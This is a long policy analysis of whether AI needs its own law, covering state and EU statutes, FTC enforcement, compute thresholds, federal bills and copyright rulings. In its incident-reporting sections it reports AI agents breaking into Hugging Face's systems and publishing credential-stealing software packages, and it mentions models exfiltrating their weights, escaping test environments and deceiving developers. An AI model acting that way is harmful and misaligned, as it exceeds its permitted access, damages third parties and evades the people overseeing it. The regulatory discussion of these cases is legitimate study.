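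Colorado's act covers almost any program that uses personal data to score or rank people, including an old-fashioned credit scorecard, although people still call it an AI law. It also leaves much of the oversight to existing regulators. It largely exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, many health-care providers, and insurers that comply with the state's rules on algorithms. A lender can use the refusal notice that federal law requires if the notice also contains what Colorado requires. The act therefore adds most in fields such as hiring, where federal law requires no explanation.

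California has rules that start on the same day as Colorado's act. They apply only if software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement, while Colorado's act also covers software that helps a person decide (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

| Decision | What a rejected applicant can learn |
|---|---|
| Loan, under federal law | The specific reasons for the refusal |
| Job, under federal law | Usually nothing |
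| Job, under Colorado's new act | That software influenced the decision, what role it played and what kinds of data it used |
| Job, under California's new rules | How the system processed the applicant's data and how the employer used the output, but only if no person was meaningfully involved |

Colorado's notice would help someone in Mobley's position learn whether there was a program to complain about. California's notice might not, because Workday says recruiters make the decisions. Neither notice would show how the program treated older applicants as a group.

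Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that companies will get the final rules only shortly before they have to comply. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw wants a grace period of at least twelve months. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked in October for stronger rules.

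### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. In April 2023 its chair, Lina Khan, joined officials from three other agencies in declaring that existing law applied to AI. That December the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human one.

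Under President Trump, the commission kept acting against false claims about AI. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. It also ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots.

But in December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews. Khan's commission had treated supplying the tool as unfair in itself. The new leadership said the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The objection has some force, since people can also write fake reviews with a word processor, but Rytr's tool could generate thousands of them on request. In July 2026 the FTC proposed using its authority over deception against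 state AI laws.

Congress did not change the FTC's statute between these decisions. The FTC used the same text to justify action against AI companies in 2024 and, in 2026, against states that regulate AI. Anyone who relies on existing law has to expect such reversals, but an AI statute enforced by the same commission would not prevent them.

The FTC's powers also have limits unrelated to AI. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering victims' money.

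### The British alternative

In a 2023 white paper, the UK government made it official policy to rely on existing regulators to oversee AI. It set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and asked regulators to apply them in their own fields. It gave the regulators no new powers, and Parliament did not have to pass an AI law.

The government later offered the regulators £10 million to help them prepare, which a committee of MPs called clearly insufficient in 2024. Hiring is again an example of the problem, because it has no regulator of its own. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law across the economy, and its basic budget had stayed at about £17 million since 2016 despite inflation.

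Parliament has made exceptions where existing powers were plainly inadequate. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an approval system for self-driving cars, which the government plans to have fully in place in 2027. A company will be legally responsible for how an approved car drives, and the person in the driving seat will not face prosecution for the car's mistakes. The Act therefore addresses the problem the San Bruno police faced.

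Another gap was that the Online Safety Act 2023 did not cover some chatbots, because it mainly covers search engines and services on which users share content with each other. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok because X is a social network, which the act covers. A month later the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

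The British approach still applies to most uses of AI, but Parliament now makes exceptions to it, one problem at a time. The government has found it harder to decide what to do about models used across all sectors. In July 2024 it promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly postponed the bill.

### Which gaps come from AI?

A regulatory gap comes from AI if it would remain even if the regulator had more money and determined leaders, and if it would rarely arise with human decision-makers or conventional software. Few of the gaps in these fields meet both conditions.

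| Gap | Would money and will close it? | Would it arise without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Police can't ticket a car with no driver | No | No |
| Retraining changes a device after clearance | No, the FDA needed a new power | Less often |
| A lender can't identify the main reason for a refusal | Only partly | Rarely |
| The FDA did not review Epic's sepsis model | Probably | Yes |
| Applicants don't know that software scored them | No | Yes, with any scoring program |
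| The FTC usually can't fine a first offence | No | Yes |
| Federal agencies stopped pursuing disparate impact | Yes | Yes |

The gaps in the first three rows are evidence that AI is new, but regulators and legislators have mostly dealt with them through narrow changes. Credit is the hardest case, because a rule against unexplained refusals doesn't give a lender a way to find the true reason. The gaps in the next three rows result from a mix of weak enforcement and old weaknesses in the law, and the one in the last row is a political choice.

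Someone who thinks AI is exceptional could reply that it overwhelms agencies whose budgets were once adequate. One vendor's software can screen applicants for thousands of employers, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. The concern about workload is fair, but when many employers share a vendor, enforcement can also become cheaper, since one investigation of the vendor could replace thousands of investigations of employers.

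A new statute doesn't fix a staff shortage either. Colorado's act covers seven fields, from education to public benefits. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to enforce it in the first year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one additional post.

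## Do general-purpose models need rules and a regulator of their own?

A sector regulator gains authority over a general-purpose model only once someone uses it in that sector, for example to read scans, refuse loans or drive a car. If the model does harm while its developer is still testing it, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, no medical, credit or transport regulator has jurisdiction.

### Four differences from task-specific AI

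Lawmakers designed most of the past decade's AI policy for systems built for a single task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways general-purpose models violate that policy's assumptions.

They argue first from purpose. Hiring, lending and tenant-screening programs all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about bias and explanation, and one law can cover them. A general-purpose model can screen tenants too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code. These uses have little in common except the technical properties of the model, so rules for the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

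Testing is also harder because a model trained to predict the next word, unlike a tumour detector, has no single task on which to count errors. Evaluators instead measure general abilities such as reasoning, which may reveal little about how the model performs in a particular job. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, for asking developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, since harm depends on how people use it. Their objection holds for discrimination, which depends heavily on the employer, but less so for hacking, because laboratory tests can reveal a model's ability to break into computers.

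General-purpose models also raise legal questions that older systems rarely did, including questions about copyright in their output, libel, voice-cloning fraud and help with weapons. Each area has its own law and its own experts. Copyright lawyers have argued for decades about fair use, while experts on biological weapons rely on precaution and control of materials. An agency that regulated everything called AI would need expertise in all these areas.

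Finally, several companies may shape one product. Suppose one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it on medical records, and a third builds it into an app for hospitals. Product law usually holds the supplier of a component liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. This works for a tyre, which a court can examine separately from the car. Fine-tuning changes the original weights, so a court would struggle to say which company's choice caused a bad answer. Wang and colleagues don't want the original developers to escape responsibility, because there are few of them and everyone else depends on what they release.

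The paper recommends regulating uses and consequences. Governments should regulate by technical specification only if three conditions hold:

1. Technology-neutral law is impractical for the risk.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the special rule outweigh its harms.

Copyright fails the first condition, since the law on copying applies whatever tool someone uses. Wang and colleagues argue that nuclear safety meets it, because a meltdown is too severe and irreversible to deal with afterwards. They think catastrophic harm from AI may call for similar treatment. They would also strengthen barriers outside AI. Someone who gets a pathogen's design from a model still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen the suppliers. Hacking has fewer barriers of this kind, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an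 internet connection.

### What a compute threshold catches

A law about powerful models has to specify which models are powerful. Most such laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train the model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York use 10²⁶. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters in the model, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data.

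| | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU's threshold? | Yes | No |
| Above California's and New York's? | No | No |

DeepSeek built R1 on the model in the right-hand column, which neither threshold would have caught.

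Wang and colleagues warn that such proxies cover both too much and too little. A compute threshold could catch a harmless climate model and miss a low-compute bot that spreads misinformation. The EU and California easily fixed the climate example by applying their thresholds only to general-purpose models. Missing harmful systems is harder to avoid, and the problem grows as developers learn to do more with less compute. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a little over two years after a model took 10²⁷ operations to train, a developer could match it with 10²⁶.

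Cheaper chips cause the opposite error. On a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. As the price falls, more companies will train models that exceed the threshold but are well behind the best. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more dangerous models and catch more harmless ones every year.

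Compute still has an advantage over tests of ability, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It works best as a first filter that an agency can correct. In the EU, the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that a model above it poses none. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

### The EU's two sets of rules

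The EU's AI Act began as a product-safety law regulating uses of AI. According to the European Commission, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect this month. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, are legal but subject to heavy obligations, which the EU has postponed until December 2027.

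A chatbot with no fixed purpose did not fit this scheme, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Every provider must document its model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties across the EU.

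Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these roles to good practice in other safety-critical industries, so even the special regime for models borrows from ordinary ones.

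The two parts of the act work poorly together when a model does harm during testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to the break-in, and "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects, so the act, read literally, required no report.

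The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the list and mention models that copy their own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a breach can count when the model is the attacker. This reading suits the purpose of the duty, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

Another problem is that the act generally applies only to models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model mainly responsible for the incident. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that this brought the incident under the act, because a model need only contribute indirectly to an incident for the act to apply. The act might not cover a similar attack by unreleased models alone.

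OpenAI reported the break-in but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The gap exists because the definition is modeled on product law, which barely covers things a company hasn't sold. A chemical plant, by contrast, may have to report a dangerous leak during a trial run, before it has sold anything. A clearer definition would bring AI developers closer to that ordinary rule.

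### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

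SB 53 defines an incident even more narrowly than the EU does. LawAI points out that developers must report stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if these cause death or injury. Other harm counts only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company may meet none of these conditions. It is also unknown whether OpenAI trained the internal model involved in the July break-in with enough compute for SB 53 to apply.

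LawAI wants developers to report events such as autonomous cyberattacks for all their general-purpose models, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend amendments. In November, the state also announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

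New York's RAISE Act originally went further. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law, and they dropped the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee these developers.

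### Three federal proposals

The federal government already reviews some frontier models before release. Executive Order 14409 calls the review voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing system. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

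Three proposals would replace this with written rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department, relying on private verifiers | New body in the Commerce Department, relying on private verifiers | New body in the Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies |
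| Before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluation and government approval | Government tests against binding standards, including before internal use |
| New liability rule | None that Hashim and colleagues report | None that Hashim and colleagues report | Developers answer for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

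All three would let the government block a dangerous model. They differ mainly in whether a developer can release a model that nobody has proved dangerous. MONITOR makes the developer wait for approval, while FRONTIER allows the release unless the government intervenes. A slow agency would therefore delay releases under MONITOR but could let a dangerous model through under FRONTIER.

The July version of FRONTIER, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan, would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called an earlier draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. The November revision sets a federal minimum instead. Obernolte has not formally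 joined it.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's November essay overlaps with these bills. It proposes risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would also let the government stop risky training as well as risky releases. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

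The wait would matter most if AI were speeding up its own development. If a company needs 300 days to build each generation, a 75-day wait makes the cycle 25% longer. If AI reduces the work to 50 days, the same wait makes the cycle two and a half times as long. The phrase "much stronger" is the weak point, because a company could try to avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. Evaluators inside the company could notice this more easily than an agency that saw only finished models.

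### Banks, aircraft, drugs and reactors

Supporters of evaluators inside AI companies compare them to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. The comparison fits in one respect, since danger in both industries can build up where the public can't see it. But access alone doesn't prevent failure. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Evaluators who could only publish reports would have less power than those supervisors did.

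Amodei's June essay used the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. The agency certifies each aircraft design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, and congressional investigators criticised this practice after the two 737 MAX crashes. Other parts of aviation safety would be easier to copy. A separate board investigates accidents, and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. LawAI suggests similar protection for AI companies that report incidents.

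The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for a particular disease after trials in patients who have it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test in this way. But doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so the agency doesn't control every use of a drug either. Speed is a bigger obstacle to a similar approval process for models, because drug trials take years and a frontier model can be out of date within months.

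The history of nuclear power suggests that it is risky to put a regulator in an agency that also promotes industry. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided those jobs in 1974, after critics argued that they conflicted. All three federal proposals would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because inspectors can count fuel rods, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another.

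Governments created these agencies because the industries were dangerous, without deciding that ordinary law didn't apply to them. Someone who considers AI an ordinary technology can therefore support an AI regulator. The analogies give less support to the most unusual proposals, since aviation regulators don't limit how quickly Boeing may design its next aircraft.

Chemicals may be a closer precedent for something with many uses. Under a 1976 law, an American company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical, and the agency can restrict the chemical. The precedent isn't wholly encouraging, because the law left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market, and in 1991 a court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos. The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024.

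### Capture, entrenchment and expertise

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". This is Lonsdale's fear again, that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers gives some support to the worry about influence. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that it used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million, and would have let courts halt a model for 45 days. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft was too weak, because it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now and could have forestalled stronger laws. A revenue exemption reduces the danger Sacks fears, that heavy rules will keep competitors out, but it doesn't address Hashim's concern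 that light rules will keep out heavier ones.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations signed a letter to the Senate that addresses both (ARI, 2026). They want the government to set the safety standards, independent auditors to check every advanced model, and states to keep the right to add rules. Capturing one authority would then not be enough, as with Teachout's many enforcers. Capture is also possible without a regulator, because companies can lobby the officials who run the present informal reviews, and outsiders have no published standard to compare the results with.

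Private verifiers may not be independent, even if they compete with one another. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supports a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Verifiers would have the same incentive to please their clients if developers could choose and pay them.

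How much a rule burdens small companies depends on who has to comply. A fixed cost of $20 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. A revenue threshold can exempt the smaller company, but it does so even if that company's model is just as dangerous. California compromises by requiring every frontier developer to report incidents but only the largest to publish safety plans.

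The most serious practical objection concerns expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models. If the unit can examine ten models a year and companies submit thirty, it must delay twenty or approve them without proper checks. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Industry fees could fund the testing, as they have funded part of the FDA's drug reviews since 1992, though an agency that depends on that money may find it harder to be strict.

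A narrow remit would also help. A model regulator could concentrate on hacking, weapons and loss of control, and leave copyright and hiring to the authorities that already understand them. It could still help other regulators. When a hospital wants to use a chatbot, for example, the FDA knows what evidence of safety to look for, and the model regulator could obtain the developer's test records for it.

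## Do the same organisations argue both claims?

OpenAI treated AI as both ordinary and extraordinary in the suggestions for a national AI plan that it sent the White House in March 2025. It asked for a copyright policy that protects the "freedom to learn", which likens training a model to what a student does. In the same document, it announced an "Intelligence Age" and asked for relief from state AI laws.

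OpenAI explains the first claim by saying that its models learn patterns from works and do not replicate them for the public. That explanation concerns how training works, while the "Intelligence Age" claim concerns what AI will do to the economy, so both could be true. They would contradict each other only if they concerned the same property of the same system at the same time.

Air Canada came much closer to a real contradiction when it used a chatbot to speak for it on its website, then denied responsibility for what the chatbot said. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He sought the money, and a Canadian tribunal ruled for him in 2024. The tribunal remarked that Air Canada was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

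### Is training a model like reading a book?

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, and the two that matter most here are the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

AI companies argue that a model learns from books as people do, and that nobody needs an author's permission to learn from a book. Many authors reply that a machine that copies millions of books and can write new ones in minutes is a new kind of thing. The US Copyright Office largely agreed with them in a May 2025 report, noting that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training involves perfect copies.

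| | A person who reads a novel | A company that trains a model on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made | None | At least one complete copy |
| What remains afterwards | An incomplete memory | Weights, which can sometimes reproduce passages |
| What can follow | A few books in a lifetime | As many texts as customers request |

The company needs a fair use defence and the reader doesn't, because copyright restricts copying but not reading (first row). The third row bears on the market for the original. The comparison with reading may therefore describe fairly well what a model takes from a novel but still be a poor guide to the harm that follows.

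Two federal judges in California, ruling two days apart in June 2025, disagreed about whether training AI on books is like teaching children to write. In a suit that writers brought against Anthropic, William Alsup wrote that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Vince Chhabria, in a suit against Meta, replied that teaching children is "not remotely like" making a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. He thought those works could ruin the market for the originals even if none of them copied the originals' text.

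Both judges nevertheless found the training in their cases to be fair use. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of a flooded market, but he said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated books to build a library. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, which Luccioni and LaCroix describe as the largest known copyright recovery. The comparison between training and reading helped the authors on the piracy claim, because a person who steals a book to learn from it has still stolen it.

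A federal appeals court needed neither comparison to decide a case in September 2026. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, and based the questions in them on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the research service Westlaw. ROSS called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025), and accused Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, of trying to suppress new technology.

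In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS used them for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

ROSS argued from novelty and lost to an argument from ordinariness, while Anthropic had benefited from an ordinary comparison with schoolchildren. In copyright, calling AI ordinary doesn't decide who wins, because the judge still has to choose which ordinary thing it resembles, such as a reader or a rival who copies.

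The Third Circuit left generative AI for another case because ROSS's program only returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning on generative models almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Defendants' worry seems better founded if they sell a model's answers in competition with the publisher whose articles it learned from than if the model learned from novels and writes computer code.

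*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by the authors' advocacy group Authors Alliance, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force because Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the judges they summarise.

### The slowdown and the antitrust waiver

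On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, because American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition.

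His reason was that a company that slows down alone may lose the lead to its rivals. In July, employees of several leading companies had described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

An antitrust waiver for AI companies would be an AI-specific rule more lenient than the general law. In June, Amodei had compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, whose makers have no such waiver. But he was arguing for outside testing, and the comparison doesn't commit him to a view about competition. Congress has also granted a waiver of this sort outside AI. In 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks.

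On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

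The plaintiffs also argue both claims. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. He is relying on the Sherman Act of 1890 to prevent that.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs quote both Altman, who said that OpenAI's safety work would not wait for a waiver, and Amodei, who said that coordinating the pace would need one. Both statements can be right if they concern different conduct. Competitors can usually share a method for testing dangerous models without restricting competition, but an agreement to release new models more slowly restricts it directly.

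Safety is a poor defence for the second kind of agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The subscribers' difficulty is proving that the companies made an agreement at all, since four executives can announce similar opinions on the same day without committing themselves to anything.

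Washington was divided about an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had tried to legislate for one. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposts an account of two Senate Republicans attacking the idea on 15 September. At that month's hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Hawley told the industry that developers should face ordinary product liability. According to Talking Points Memo's summary of his reply to the companies, Sacks also saw no need to suspend antitrust law.

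The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Whether the suspicion is fair depends largely on scope, because permission to exchange test results would do little to protect anyone's market share, but permission to agree on release dates could do a lot. Amodei asked for something narrow, but Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

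### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" made it "sound fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He expected the technology to be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in".

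In the same speech he treated its dangers as familiar, saying that every major new technology brings challenges and that super intelligence is "no exception", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He rejected international control as a "globalist scheme", although leaders of more than twenty countries had just called for binding safety measures.

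The speech fits the administration's campaign against state AI laws, since both rest on the view that AI is too valuable to slow down. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because one is about how much AI will achieve and the other about how dangerous it is, but the two are hard to separate. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes Trump also telling the assembly that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". If a technology can determine which country dominates the world, someone who stole it or lost control of it could presumably do great damage.

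Trump said "we have to be careful", but gave no reason why such power should carry only ordinary risks. Instead, he compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. The comparison doesn't help his case, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing global warming.

The new name doesn't change which systems a statute covers, because Congress defined "artificial intelligence" in a 2020 law and a president can't amend that definition in a speech. The name could still mislead, because "superintelligence" already means intelligence beyond human ability, and Walker could not establish whether Trump meant that. Under a literal reading of his instruction, federal documents would apply the term to a program that sorts job applications.

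### Suing under one law and asking for another

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses OpenAI of facilitating the shooting at Florida State University, and the state is already suing the company under existing law. He also wants a new statute. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the statute would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes.

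An existing law can cover an act but punish it too lightly or make it too hard to prove. Legislators increase penalties for fraud, for example, without implying that fraud used to be legal. Florida would therefore have a good answer if OpenAI asked why the state needs a new law when the old one already forbids what the company did.

Uthmeier would contradict himself if he told legislators that existing law doesn't reach chatbots while telling a judge that it does. What officials tell legislators can later count against them in court. The Food and Drug Administration told Congress for decades that it had no authority over tobacco, then tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 2000, partly because Congress had passed several tobacco laws on the understanding that the agency lacked this power.

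### Critics who think AI is overrated

Some critics who say that companies exaggerate what AI can do still want laws written for it. Luccioni and LaCroix regard warnings of catastrophe as "sophisticated marketing hype", because warnings that a product could destroy civilisation imply that it is very powerful. They would apply existing law to AI companies and add new laws for particular uses. They suggest the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer as a model for keeping such laws current. Under that treaty, expert panels regularly review the science and propose amendments.

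An organisation can consistently argue that AI works less well than people believe and that it needs regulating when the harm comes from relying on it too much. Suppose a hospital program recommends 10,000 doses a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If pharmacists check every dose and catch 95% of the errors, 10 wrong doses reach patients. If the vendor's advertising persuades the hospital to stop checking, all 200 wrong doses reach them. A rule that requires checks, or forbids unproven claims of accuracy, makes sense because the program is worse than people believe.

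Sinha wants to get rid of "mythological language" about AI so that governments can regulate it effectively. He objects to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations". He argues that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so the word disguises a "structural unreliability".

A critic who denied that models can break into computers but wanted developers to test every model for that ability would be inconsistent, unless she had another reason for the test, such as exposing false advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix mostly avoid this inconsistency because they are wary of licences and compute thresholds, which they warn may protect the established companies.

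Their view that AI's abilities are exaggerated is less well supported. They cite an experiment from early 2025 in which programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but coding models have improved enormously since then. They have a stronger case when they say that large language models have so far been of little use against climate change. Claims that AI is exaggerated, like claims that it is new, can be true of some abilities and false of others.

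### What a convenient argument proves

A company that calls AI ordinary or extraordinary depending on which lowers its costs is probably choosing its claims for their effect. This is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't refute either claim, although critics often treat it as a refutation. The comparison between training and reading would be just as strong if someone with no stake in AI had made it. Similarly, catastrophe may be possible even if Teachout is right that AI companies predict it to escape ordinary law.

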